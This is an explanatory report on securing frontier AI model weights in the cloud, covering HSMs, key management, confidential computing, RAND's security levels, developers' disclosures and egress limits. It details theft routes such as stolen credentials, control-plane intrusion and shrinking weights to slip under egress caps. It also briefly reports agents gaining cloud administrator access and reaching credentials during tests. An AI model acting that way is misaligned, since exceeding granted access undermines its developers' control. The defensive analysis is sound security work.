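# Hardware-held encryption keys and the security of frontier AI model weights in the cloud

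## How a key held in hardware protects an encrypted model

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that creates and stores cryptographic keys, and encrypts or decrypts with them without releasing them in unencrypted form. Cloud providers rent HSMs to their customers, usually through a key management service (KMS), which uses keys for callers authorized by a policy. A company that trains AI models and stores them in the cloud can encrypt each model and keep the key in an HSM. Someone who steals the disks or downloads the stored file then gets nothing usable. But a server must decrypt the model before running it, so much of the model's security depends on who can get the HSM to help decrypt it and how well the server protects the decrypted copy.

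### Why a stolen model stays stolen

The secret to be protected is the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's output is good. The model then answers a user by running the user's input through a very long calculation that uses the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of access that companies give to their models, from none to a free download of the weights. Many of the leading models fall in between. Customers send requests over the internet and get answers back, while the weights stay on servers that the company controls.

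The research organisation RAND (2024) singled out the weights in its study of AI security because they are the product of every expensive part of training. Rebuilding a frontier model (one that matches or beats the best of its day) takes chips, data and engineering improvements. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By RAND's count, someone who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the calculation, and computing power to run it. A thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words.

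Theft also removes the developer's control over how the stolen copy is used. While a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, an adversary with the weights could strip out the safeguards and redistribute an unconstrained version at scale. The developer could not recall those copies. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about models that companies publish deliberately. A hosting site can take the file down, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it or post it elsewhere. They expect stolen weights to pose similar risks, potentially without any of the mitigations that can accompany a deliberate release.

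Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had "irreversibly leaked", and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Both companies had already given those models to selected outsiders, which may be why RAND described leaks while Bengio and colleagues knew of no thefts. There is no public record of an intruder defeating a cloud's key management to take a closed frontier model, so evidence about how well the keys protect weights has to come from attacks on other kinds of data.

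### Encrypting two terabytes with a 32-byte key

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes, has a file size of 10¹² × 2 = 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). This is consistent with RAND's description of frontier models as needing terabytes of storage.

Cloud services limit the size of each encryption request, so the HSM can't encrypt the whole model file at once. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, caps a direct request at 4 KB to keep HSM operations fast, according to its *Encrypt* page. Google Cloud's limit is 64 KiB, according to its *Envelope encryption* guide. At 4 KB per request, encrypting the model would take nearly half a billion requests, and decrypting it would take as many again each time a server loaded it.

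Customers with large files therefore use envelope encryption, which means encrypting the data with one key and then encrypting that key with another. The data key encrypts the weights. The wrapping key, which lives in the HSM, encrypts the data key. Write *W* for the weights, *D* for the data key and *K* for the wrapping key:

$$C = \text{Encrypt}(D, W) \qquad E = \text{Encrypt}(K, D)$$

The developer stores *C*, the encrypted weights, and *E*, the encrypted data key, and erases the plain copy of *D*. *C* and *E* can be kept on the same disk because *E* is useless without *K*. The developer could encrypt *K* under another key, but as AWS points out, the chain has to end with a key in plaintext, or nobody could decrypt anything. The HSM provides a safe place to keep that last key.

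A data key is usually a random string of 256 bits, or 32 bytes. There are 2²⁵⁶ such strings, about 10⁷⁷, which is too many for anyone to find the right one by trying them. Google Cloud advises customers to generate the data key on their own machines and send it to the KMS for wrapping. At AWS, the KMS can generate the key and return two copies, one plain and one encrypted, according to AWS's *GenerateDataKey* page. In this pattern, neither KMS uses the data key to encrypt the weights. The weights are encrypted outside the KMS, so a plain copy of the data key exists outside the HSM from the start.

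The usual cipher for the weights is AES-GCM, which hides the data and also attaches a tag that exposes any tampering. It has a size limit of its own. Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, the US government standard for it, gives the capacity as about 64 gigabytes per use. The limit comes from a counter. AES-GCM works through a message in blocks of 16 bytes and numbers them with a 32-bit counter, and two of the counter's values are unavailable for data. The longest message is therefore

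$$(2^{32} - 2) \times 16 = 2^{36} - 32 = 68{,}719{,}476{,}704 \text{ bytes,}$$

a hair under 64 GiB. Smith (2017), in *RFC Errata*, reaches the same number from the bound in the standard, in the course of correcting an internet specification that was one byte off. Dividing 2 × 10¹² by that figure gives 29.1, so the developer has to cut the model into at least 30 pieces.

One data key can encrypt all 30 pieces, provided that each piece gets its own initialization vector, a value that must never repeat under the same key. Dworkin warns that repeating one "may compromise the security assurance almost entirely". Real software uses much smaller pieces than it has to. AWS's encryption library for customers works in 4 KB frames by default, which would split this model into about 488 million frames, and it numbers them automatically.

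Loading the model reverses all this:

1. A server that is about to run the model fetches the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key from storage.
2. The server sends the encrypted data key to the KMS, along with credentials that show which identity is asking.
3. The KMS checks the key policy, the rules that say who may use or administer the wrapping key. If the policy allows the request, an HSM decrypts the data key and the KMS returns it to the server.
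4. The server decrypts the weights, piece by piece, into its own memory. AWS recommends erasing the plain data key from memory afterwards.

The HSM processes only 32 of the 2 trillion bytes involved, and the weights never enter it, either on the way into storage or on the way out. This makes the scheme practical, because a modest number of HSMs can serve a large fleet of servers. It is also the scheme's main limitation, because the HSM does nothing after the third step and something else has to protect the weights from then on.

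RAND counts the large size of frontier models as a help to defenders, because terabytes are hard to move without anyone noticing. The data key has no such protection, since it is only 64 characters long in hexadecimal. A thief also needs the 2 TB of encrypted weights, so size remains an obstacle to the theft as a whole. But a thief who has both can decrypt the weights on any computer without any further call to the KMS, and disabling the wrapping key at that point would not stop the decryption. Re-encrypting the model under a new data key helps only if the thief has not yet copied the old file.

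### HSM, TPM, virtual TPM and cloud KMS

"Hardware-backed" keys can rely on several kinds of devices and services, which offer quite different assurances.

The HSM is physically the strongest of them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security Considerations for Hardware Security Module as a Service* (2024) describes a device with a dedicated cryptographic processor, a hardware source of random numbers, and a tamper-resistant case whose sensors trigger the deletion of sensitive keys if someone interferes with it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) consider a validated HSM best practice for keys that guard highly sensitive data. Their *Use Secure Cloud Key Management Practices* (2024) calls extracting a key "extremely difficult" unless its owner has configured it for export. Some HSM keys are exportable, and an attacker with the right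 permissions can obtain one of those without defeating the hardware.

A customer can rent an HSM that is shared, partitioned or dedicated. If customers share the device, the provider's software keeps their data apart, and a flaw in that software could let one customer reach another's data. If the device is partitioned, each customer has separate administrators and access controls on the same physical machine. NSA and CISA see some risk that one tenant could read another's memory through a side channel, meaning indirect traces of the device's activity. A dedicated HSM avoids both risks but makes the customer fully responsible for running it, which is itself a risk if the customer lacks the expertise. NSA and CISA describe this option as rare and used mostly by large organisations that have to satisfy regulations.

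Most customers instead use a cloud KMS and never deal with an HSM directly. At AWS, the KMS keys never leave the HSMs unencrypted, and the HSMs are validated at Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. The provider runs the service and maintains the hardware, while the customer decides who may use each key. NSA and CISA say the customer is responsible for defining key management roles and policies under every service model.

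Customers can also keep their keys outside the provider's systems. At AWS, a customer can back a KMS key with an external device, such as an HSM in the customer's own data centre. The strictest option is to encrypt everything before uploading it and never give the cloud a key. NSA and CISA note that this is incompatible with nearly every cloud service, because services other than storage need decrypted data. A rented server that runs a model is one such service, so the weights end up decrypted on the provider's machines wherever the wrapping key is kept.

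A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component in a single computer that holds some keys and records what software the machine started with. If someone has altered the operating system, the record changes, and the TPM can withhold the key to the disk. Cloud customers seldom get a physical TPM, since they rent virtual machines, several of which may share one computer. Instead, they get a virtual TPM (vTPM), which the cloud platform emulates in software. *HSM and TPM Failures in Cloud* (Shaikh and Fernandes e Fizardo, 2025) explains that a standard vTPM often relies on the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical server into virtual machines. An attacker who controls the hypervisor may therefore be able to defeat the vTPM without tampering with any chip.

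| | What it holds | Who administers it | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSM | Long-lived keys, such as wrapping keys, that many machines rely on | The provider if customers share it; the customer if it is dedicated | Non-exportable keys stay inside, even against someone with physical access |
| Cloud KMS | Key policies, and keys that HSMs usually protect | The provider runs the service; the customer sets roles and policies | Only callers that the policy allows can use a key |
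| TPM | Keys for one computer, and a record of the software it started with | The owner of the computer, which in a cloud is the provider | Keys stay in the component, and altered startup software shows up in the record |
| vTPM | The same, for one virtual machine | The provider's platform runs it; the customer uses it from inside the virtual machine | The same as a TPM, as long as the software underneath is sound |

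These components do different jobs. In the 2 TB example, the HSM holds the wrapping key, the KMS controls which requests reach it, and a TPM or vTPM could supply evidence that the server requesting the data key started up with approved software.

### Copying the key, using the key, reading the weights

"Is the key safe?" turns out to be too coarse a question to ask about an encrypted model. It runs together three others:

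1. Can someone copy the key?
2. Can the wrong party use the key?
3. Can someone read the decrypted weights where they run?

HSM makers and cloud providers are fairly confident that keys held in hardware can't be copied, and they have good grounds for this in the case of the wrapping key. But the data key leaves the KMS unencrypted each time an authorised server loads the model in the normal way, so an attacker needs only access to one of those servers at the right moment to copy it.

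The HSM does very little to stop the wrong party from using a key. It performs the decryptions that the KMS passes to it, and the KMS passes on whatever the key policy permits. An intruder who has stolen an authorised server's credentials can send a request that looks like the server's own and receive the data key, even though the wrapping key never leaves the HSM. NSA and CISA warn of attackers who try to gather enough permissions to extract keys directly from a cloud KMS, and advise customers to limit those permissions and monitor the requests. That advice is sound, but it concerns managing permissions, and the HSM's tamper resistance does not help with that.

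Anyone who can read the memory of the server running the model can copy the decrypted weights from it without a key.

What an intruder can do depends on which part of the cloud they control. Engineers divide a cloud into a control plane and a data plane. The control plane is the set of administrative interfaces for creating and changing identities, permissions, machines and keys. The data plane is where workloads run and servers read, decrypt and process data. In the example, fetching the encrypted weights, requesting the data key and running the model happen in the data plane. Starting the server, assigning its identity and writing the key policy happen in the control plane.

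An intruder in the data plane has, at first, only the access of the machine or account he has broken into. If that machine has no permission to use the wrapping key, the KMS will refuse its requests. An intruder with administrative rights in the control plane may be able to change those permissions. Depending on his rights, he could start a new server, give it an authorised identity, or rewrite the key policy. The HSM would still work as designed, but it would be carrying out the intruder's requests. Control-plane intrusions are therefore the hard case for hardware-held keys, and an HSM's certification gives little assurance against them.

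Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are the main attempt to protect data while a computer is using it. A TEE is a hardware-isolated area whose memory should be unreadable to the host's operating system, hypervisor and administrators. Well-known versions include Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Microsoft's Azure uses SEV-SNP to encrypt the memory of some virtual machines so that the hypervisor cannot read it. Confidential computing means processing data inside a TEE that can also prove what software it is running. The proof, called an attestation, is a statement of the running software that the hardware signs. A KMS can require an attestation before it releases a data key. Shaikh and Fernandes e Fizardo cite two successful attacks on TEEs. In PLATYPUS, researchers recovered protected secrets by analysing power consumption. In Heckler, a malicious hypervisor broke the isolation of confidential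 virtual machines by sending them crafted interrupts.

### Four ways around the hardware

Shaikh and Fernandes e Fizardo sort the failures of key hardware in real clouds into four categories. Misconfiguration means badly set permissions, firewalls or storage, which can give someone access to encrypted data without attacking the key. In API abuse, a remote attacker calls sensitive operations, such as exporting or deleting a key, through the interface that a service offers to other software. In privilege escalation, an attacker with limited access gains administrator rights over the cryptographic module. With shared tenancy, one customer's data or keys may leak to another customer on the same equipment.

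Misconfiguration, API abuse and privilege escalation all tend to let an unauthorized party use a key without copying it. Shared tenancy can also expose the key itself or the data in memory. These categories overlap a good deal, and a single intrusion can involve several, so they work better as a checklist than as a way of counting incidents.

The paper's evidence is thinner than its title suggests. Its two main case studies are the 2019 theft of data from the American bank Capital One and ChaosDB, a flaw that researchers found in a Microsoft database service in 2021. No HSM or TPM leaked a key in either case. For Capital One, the paper claims only that the stolen credentials "potentially" reached the KMS and HSM services, depending on their permissions. The keys that ChaosDB exposed were credentials for opening databases, which are closer to passwords than to the wrapping key in an HSM. The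 paper attributes both cases to weaknesses in the cloud environment, not to flaws in encryption.

They also cite surveys by security companies to show how common such weaknesses are. In a 2021 Sonatype survey, 36% of respondents had suffered a serious cloud leak or breach within the past year. In a 2025 Check Point survey, 61% of organisations had experienced a cloud security incident. These figures cover all kinds of cloud incidents, come from companies that sell security products, and don't separate out the cases in which an attacker was able to use a key in an HSM. Still, they make it plausible that permissions go wrong far more often than tamper-resistant devices do.

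This claim is weaker than saying the devices are sound. The four categories do not clearly cover a defect in the HSM or TPM itself, or an attack by someone with physical access to the server, and researchers have demonstrated both.

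## What frontier developers and official guidance say about protecting weights

The most detailed public scale for judging how well model weights are protected comes from a 2024 RAND study. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and asked what it would take to stop increasingly capable attackers from stealing a model. They defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. The scale makes official guidance and company reports easier to judge, because these often recommend a defence without naming the attacker it should stop.

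### Five levels of attacker

RAND listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, tampered supplies and armed break-ins. The researchers included a vector if they found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts reported cases that had stayed secret. The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker. Eight of the 38 seem infeasible for amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for capable states.

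An HSM's casing resists physical penetration, which is one of the 38 attack vectors RAND lists. Many of the others have little to do with breaking a device. One category covers attacks on the access-control system itself, including theft of the secrets it relies on. Another covers ways around that system, such as bad configuration or a second, less secure copy of the weights. RAND warned that heavy spending against one category does not make up for a gap in another.

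| Level | Attackers the system should stop | What RAND asks for on keys and the running model |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Encryption of at least 128 bits, on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | 256-bit encryption, with every key in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Weights and keys on machines that no other organisation shares; access only through interfaces that make copying hard |
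| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing, with a key that the TEE creates and keeps; a hardware limit on output |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights inside an HSM-like device or on a completely isolated network; no way to recover a lost key |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. SL3 prohibits devices that hold weights or their encryption keys from also serving other organisations, and RAND noted that such sharing is common at cloud providers. Read literally, this rule excludes the shared HSMs behind an ordinary cloud KMS, even for a developer worried only about criminals and its own staff.

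These requirements are based on expert judgement, and nobody has tested a whole level against the attackers it is meant to stop. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND itself thought nobody could reach SL5 in 2024.

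### What SL4 and SL5 ask of keys

RAND sets three conditions for confidential computing at Security Level 4 (SL4). First, the trusted execution environment (TEE) must resist physical attacks, which TEEs for GPUs (the chips that run most large models) did not do at the time. Second, the TEE must itself generate the key that encrypts the weights and never release that key. Third, the TEE may run only signed code that auditors have checked in advance, and that code may output only the model's response.

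An intruder with stolen credentials could request a data key from a KMS, but could not get this key that way, because no service gives it out. Keeping a key inside one TEE is awkward for a large fleet, though, because other servers can't use it, so each TEE would seem to need its own encrypted copy of the weights. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs have since published a design that shares keys among TEEs after checking what each one is running.

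At SL5, developers can keep the weights on a network with no outside connection, from which no more than 50 GB may leave each month, after several people have reviewed it. Alternatively, they can use a new kind of device, modelled on an HSM but built for AI. It would hold all of the weights, not just a key, and would only run the model or fine-tune it (train it a little further). The hardware itself would have to block any attempt to read the weights out. RAND expected all production copies to be kept in such devices but knew of none that existed. It also asked for an enclosure that meets "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", which must be a mistake, since that standard has only four levels.

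SL5 also forbids any means of recovering the keys, so a developer who loses a key permanently loses the data it protects. That is a serious drawback, but anyone who controls the administrators' accounts could use a recovery mechanism to get the keys.

RAND suspected that no standard cloud service could meet SL4's isolation rules, which require at least a separate room for the developer's hardware, but that a more specialised service might. Nearly all the experts saw confidential computing as the next big step for protecting weights, though they did not think it was ready for production in mid-2024.

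RAND has since applied the same method to research secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 attack vectors against the techniques and know-how behind a model, and again proposes five levels. Its main recommendation is to divide the knowledge so that few people and systems hold all of it. Encrypting a single file cannot protect this knowledge, because a useful insight may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation.

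### HSMs, TPMs and the law

The clearest official advice to use an HSM comes from *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which NSA and CISA issued in April 2024 with the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies tell organisations to encrypt stored sensitive AI information, including weights, and to keep the keys in an HSM that can decrypt on demand. They address who may request decryption only through their general advice on access control.

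The agencies separately suggest isolating the weights themselves, for example in a storage vault, a restricted zone or an HSM. An ordinary HSM cannot store 2 TB of weights, so suggesting an HSM makes more sense for keys, or if it means the AI-specific device that RAND wanted built.

Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code's security appendix, signatories are to encrypt unreleased weights in transit and in storage, as appropriate, with at least 256-bit security, and to store the encryption keys securely on a trusted platform module (TPM). They are also to decrypt the weights only into temporary memory and, as appropriate, to use confidential computing with attested trusted execution environments (TEEs). A signatory may substitute another measure that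 achieves the same objective.

A TPM belongs to one computer, so it is an odd place to keep the wrapping key for a whole fleet, though it could sensibly protect a key that a single server uses. On a rented virtual machine the TPM would usually be a vTPM, and the wording doesn't settle whether a vTPM qualifies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

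California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, their cybersecurity practices for securing unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law does not prescribe encryption, HSMs or TPMs. It also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) defines the term without that condition, so theft alone would count.

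### Anthropic's measures and plans

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with the model Claude Opus 4, gives an unusually detailed account of the controls the company had already put in place to guard its weights. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is Anthropic's set of precautions for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

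One of the controls is two-party approval, which makes a single hijacked account less useful to a thief. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's agreement, and the permission soon expires. The physical key proves who the employee is and is unrelated to the keys that encrypt the weights.

The other notable control is an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave the environments that hold the weights. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and experimental. It hopes eventually to set them so low that even a thief who had broken into much of the company's systems would struggle to finish copying a model before someone noticed. Encryption gets only a brief mention, in a list of network measures.

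According to Anthropic's (2026) page on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety framework, its October 2024 plans for ASL-3 included approval by several people, an end to standing access to the weights, and fake weights as bait for intruders. By May 2025 the company reported that two-party approval and decoys were in place, along with the egress limits, which had not been on the earlier list.

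The ASL-3 standard is narrower than RAND's SL3. It covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state campaigns that do not specifically target Anthropic. It excludes state hackers who do target the company, as well as "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic widened the insider exclusion in the same month it activated the protections. The definition of these insiders includes anyone with standing access to systems that process the weights and anyone who can request temporary access, so the standard does not guarantee protection against an employee who is eligible to ask for two-party approval.

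The definition, read literally, could also cover a cloud provider's administrator who can reach those systems. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including audit logs, protection against insiders and approval for access. Its list of threats also includes attacks on cloud infrastructure providers. Anthropic's promise would cover a criminal gang that gets in through the provider, but not a state agency that does so to get Claude.

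In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and moved its detailed security goals into a separate roadmap, which it can revise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), in effect since July, keeps the roadmap. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company now has public goals where it should have commitments. That is a fair description of the plans, but Anthropic (2026) says in the roadmap that it will keep existing protections at least as rigorous as they are now. It declines to guarantee how well they will work against future attackers.

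The October 2026 roadmap mostly describes work still to do. The company aims to complete a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by July 2027, and it has added goals for the physical security of data centres. It also plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", although in May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. Since May it has built prototypes of isolated working environments, mainly to measure how much they reduce productivity, and has done less on the accompanying physical security.

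Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a list of candidate research projects from February, one of which was to study whether the company could use confidential computing throughout model research and development. In April Anthropic started two other long-term projects instead. It may still use confidential computing, since the updates show only which projects it chose to announce.

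### What the other developers disclose

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) is a statement of aims. In it, the company acknowledges that owners of other valuable secrets, such as the master keys that vouch for websites, can keep them offline, but a developer can't do that with a model that has to answer customers.

OpenAI wanted GPUs that could prove their identity, so that weights would stay encrypted until they reached an approved chip. It also wanted to keep weights away from unauthorised cloud engineers and from intruders using those engineers' credentials. This is the control-plane problem, although OpenAI did not call it that. OpenAI described confidential computing for GPUs as immature and expected it to have flaws.

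A companion post of June 2024, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, reported that several people had to approve access to the storage for research weights and that the research network allowed outgoing traffic only to listed destinations. When it released ChatGPT agent in 2025, OpenAI summed up its protection of weights as access control, hardened infrastructure, controls on outgoing traffic and monitoring, without giving figures for any of them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of its cloud during security tests and reached stored credentials, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

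Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had its own scale, but the September 2025 version uses RAND's directly. It recommends controls in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. This usefully ties each danger to a class of attacker. However, these levels are targets for models that reach certain abilities, not a description of the controls that protect Gemini's weights today.

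Meta, xAI and Microsoft say less about protecting weights. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect the riskiest models against hacking and exfiltration and to limit access to a small group of staff. xAI aimed to prevent theft by a motivated non-state actor, a standard that, like ASL-3, excludes state hackers. Microsoft tied the strength of its security to a model's assessed risk.

None of the companies, in describing these measures, identifies the HSM, KMS or TEE that holds the keys to its weights, the identities that may use those keys, or the administrators who could change who may use them. An obvious reason is to avoid informing attackers. Anthropic removed parts of its public roadmap partly for this reason, though it gives the full text to every full-time employee. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a given developer follows the American advice on HSMs, or whether a cloud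 administrator could get around it.

### How long it takes to steal two terabytes

Egress limits use the size of the weights against the thief. The time to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection, and a model of 2 TB is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. At 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for a server, the copy takes

$$\frac{1.6 \times 10^{13}}{10^{9}} = 16{,}000 \text{ seconds,}$$

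or about 4.4 hours. A thief could start in the evening and finish before anyone came to work. At 10 megabits per second the same copy takes 1.6 million seconds, or 18.5 days, which gives the security team a reasonable chance to notice and cut the connection.

RAND proposed far stricter limits. At SL3, for example, a server might return at most 400 KB per hour to the researchers using it. (RAND equates this with about 100 bits per second, but it is about 890.) At SL4, all network output from the protected environment might total no more than 5% of the size of the weights per year.

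| Limit | Full model, 2 TB | Model cut down to 4 bits per weight, 500 GB | Data key, 32 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 0.26 microseconds |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 26 microseconds |
| 5% of 2 TB per year | 20 years | 5 years | 0.01 seconds |
| 400 KB per hour | 570 years | 143 years | 0.3 seconds |

The third column is there because a thief may not need the whole file. RAND noted that models still work fairly well with each weight rounded to 4 bits, and someone who can read the decrypted weights could round them before sending them out. Some models consist of many specialised parts, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advised developers to treat a model as at least ten times smaller than it is when they set a limit. On that assumption, the transfer at 10 Mbit/s would take less than two days instead of 18.5.

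Allowances for individual staff add up as well. RAND suggested that approved researchers might each get 1 GB of output per month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need 167 years to take 2 TB, but an intruder with all 50 accounts could take 50 GB a month, enough to collect a quarter of the 4-bit version in about ten weeks. For the same arrangement, RAND also suggested a combined limit of 1% of the weights per year, which for this model is only 20 GB. The two suggestions conflict, and the combined limit is the safer one to copy.

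The experts disagreed about whether such limits are practical. Some called them an extremely useful defence that need not get in anyone's way, and others called them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work. A likely reason is that the limits affect small and large services differently. Five per cent of 2 TB per year is about 3 KB per second, or some 800 tokens per second at four characters each. That is plenty for a research group but far too little for a popular chatbot if the limit applies to the whole service. A developer with many customers has to allow much more traffic out, or spread the service over many environments, each with its own limit.

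If the limit is a setting in the cloud's control plane, an intruder with the right administrative permissions can raise it. At SL4, RAND calls for enforcing the limit in hardware, for instance with cables that can't carry more data, but a developer renting ordinary cloud servers can't choose the cables.

None of this slows the theft of a data key. Under the strictest limit in the table, a 32-byte key leaves in a third of a second. Any connection that lets the model answer a customer can also carry the key, and monitoring for unusual traffic volumes would not reveal the theft.

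An egress limit can still slow the theft of the encrypted weights, as long as it covers every place the developer stores a copy. Someone could copy a backup stored outside the limited environment at full speed.

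## The Anthropic and Pattern Labs design: releasing the key only to verified hardware

An ordinary key policy grants decryption to an identity, so someone who steals that identity's credentials can get the data key. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, describes how to grant decryption to a specific program running in a TEE instead. The paper presents a reference design and a long list of things that can go wrong, but it doesn't describe how Anthropic serves Claude.

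The design assumes an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE, including the machine it runs on, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. This attacker could be an intruder in the cloud's control plane or a dishonest cloud provider. The design aims only to keep the attacker from reading what is inside the TEE, so the attacker can still switch the service off.

The paper qualifies even that aim by adopting a standard from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, under which a TEE should make theft no longer "economically or logically viable". That standard seems reasonable for most business data, but it is harder to meet for a model that cost $200 million to train, because a thief could justify spending a great deal to steal it.

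### The three parts

The first part is the inference service, which runs the finished model and answers requests. It runs on a host machine owned by the cloud provider. Ordinary programs on the host start the TEE and relay its messages, and the TEE has no other connection to the outside. The program inside the TEE is a generic loader that fetches an encrypted model, decrypts it and runs it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against putting any secret in the loader itself, since anyone who obtains the program can reverse-engineer it. A good loader could serve many models and would seldom need to change.

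In a separate procedure, which the paper calls provisioning, the developer encrypts the model's weights and architecture before storing them. The encrypted files can then be kept in ordinary cloud storage, which has weaker protection than the TEE.

The third part is the environment where engineers write, compile and package the loader. A tool then computes a hash of the finished package, a short fingerprint called the measurement that changes if anyone alters the software. The KMS will release the data key to any genuine TEE that reports an approved measurement, so a mistake in the build environment can defeat all the later protections.

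### Attested key release, step by step

Each step of the release depends on an assumption:

1. The host starts the TEE, and the hardware measures the software in it. This assumes that the hardware measures correctly and that debug mode is off, because debug mode lets the host watch what the TEE does.
2. The TEE fetches the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key, then opens a secure connection to the KMS. All of this traffic passes through a host that may be hostile, so the TEE must check that it has really reached the KMS.
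3. The TEE creates a one-time pair of keys, one public and one private. It keeps the private key and asks the hardware to sign an attestation that contains the measurement and the public key. This assumes that nobody has stolen the hardware's signing key.
4. The KMS checks the signature and compares the measurement with the approved value. This assumes that the KMS does the check properly and that the approved software is sound.
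5. The KMS decrypts the data key with the wrapping key, encrypts it again with the TEE's public key and sends it back. This assumes that no other rule in the key policy would give the data key to a caller without an attestation.
6. The TEE recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights. This assumes that the loader has no flaw that lets the weights out.

In the earlier notation, *K* is the wrapping key, *D* the data key and *E* the encrypted data key. If *p* and *s* are the public and private halves of the one-time pair, the KMS returns *R*, from which the TEE recovers *D*:

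$$R = \text{Encrypt}(p, \text{Decrypt}(K, E)) \qquad D = \text{Decrypt}(s, R)$$

The public key has to be inside the signed attestation. If the TEE sent it separately, the host could substitute its own public key and read the reply.

Suppose an intruder controls the host and has the server's credentials. The KMS rejects any request without an attestation. If he replays an old attestation, the KMS encrypts its reply to a public key whose private half he doesn't have. If he alters the loader, its measurement changes and the KMS doesn't release the key. If he starts an unaltered loader, it will receive the key but will only do what it was written to do.

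He might then be able to use the model without stealing it, because attestation identifies the software and the chip but not who is sending the questions. The developer needs separate controls on who can query the model.

NVIDIA, which makes most AI chips, describes its own version of the procedure in *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*. A key broker receives evidence from both the processor and the GPU and forwards it to an attestation service. That service compares the evidence with stored known-good measurements, and it can pass some of the checking to NVIDIA or Intel. Splitting the work lets one service verify many kinds of hardware. It also adds systems to protect, because someone who could edit the known-good measurements could get different software approved without changing the key policy.

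### Three places for the KMS

The attestation check is only as trustworthy as the system that performs it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the KMS.

| Where the KMS runs | Who could still obtain the weights | Engineering cost |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud's own service, in the developer's account | The cloud provider, or an intruder with administrative rights over the key | Low, since some services already check attestations |
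| A system that the developer runs | The developer's own KMS administrators, or an intruder with their access | High: a secure KMS, a correct attestation check and a protected network link |
| Inside the TEE | Someone who breaks the TEE or gets bad software into it | Highest: most of the same work, plus keeping the key alive without ordinary storage |

An attacker who breaks the TEE gets the weights with every placement, because the system decrypts them there. The first two placements also give attackers other ways to get them.

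The cloud provider's own KMS is the most convenient option, but it offers the least protection against the threat the design is meant to address. The provider has physical and network access to the service and could bypass the key policy to have the data key decrypted. An administrator who can edit the policy could also remove the attestation requirement, and the TEE would then no longer protect the stored copy.

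A KMS that the developer runs elsewhere protects much better against an attacker who controls only the cloud where the model runs. It takes the decryption policy out of that cloud's control plane, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic go too far in saying that this eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. Someone still has to administer the new system, and the two companies warn later in the paper that anyone who can edit a decryption policy can in effect decrypt. If the developer rents a machine for the KMS from a second cloud provider, that provider's administrators are also a potential risk.

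The engineering work is also a real drawback. Cloud providers have spent years hardening their key services, and a developer's own KMS could easily be less secure. If it accepted a badly signed attestation, it would release the data key to a malicious program, even if the provider had done nothing wrong.

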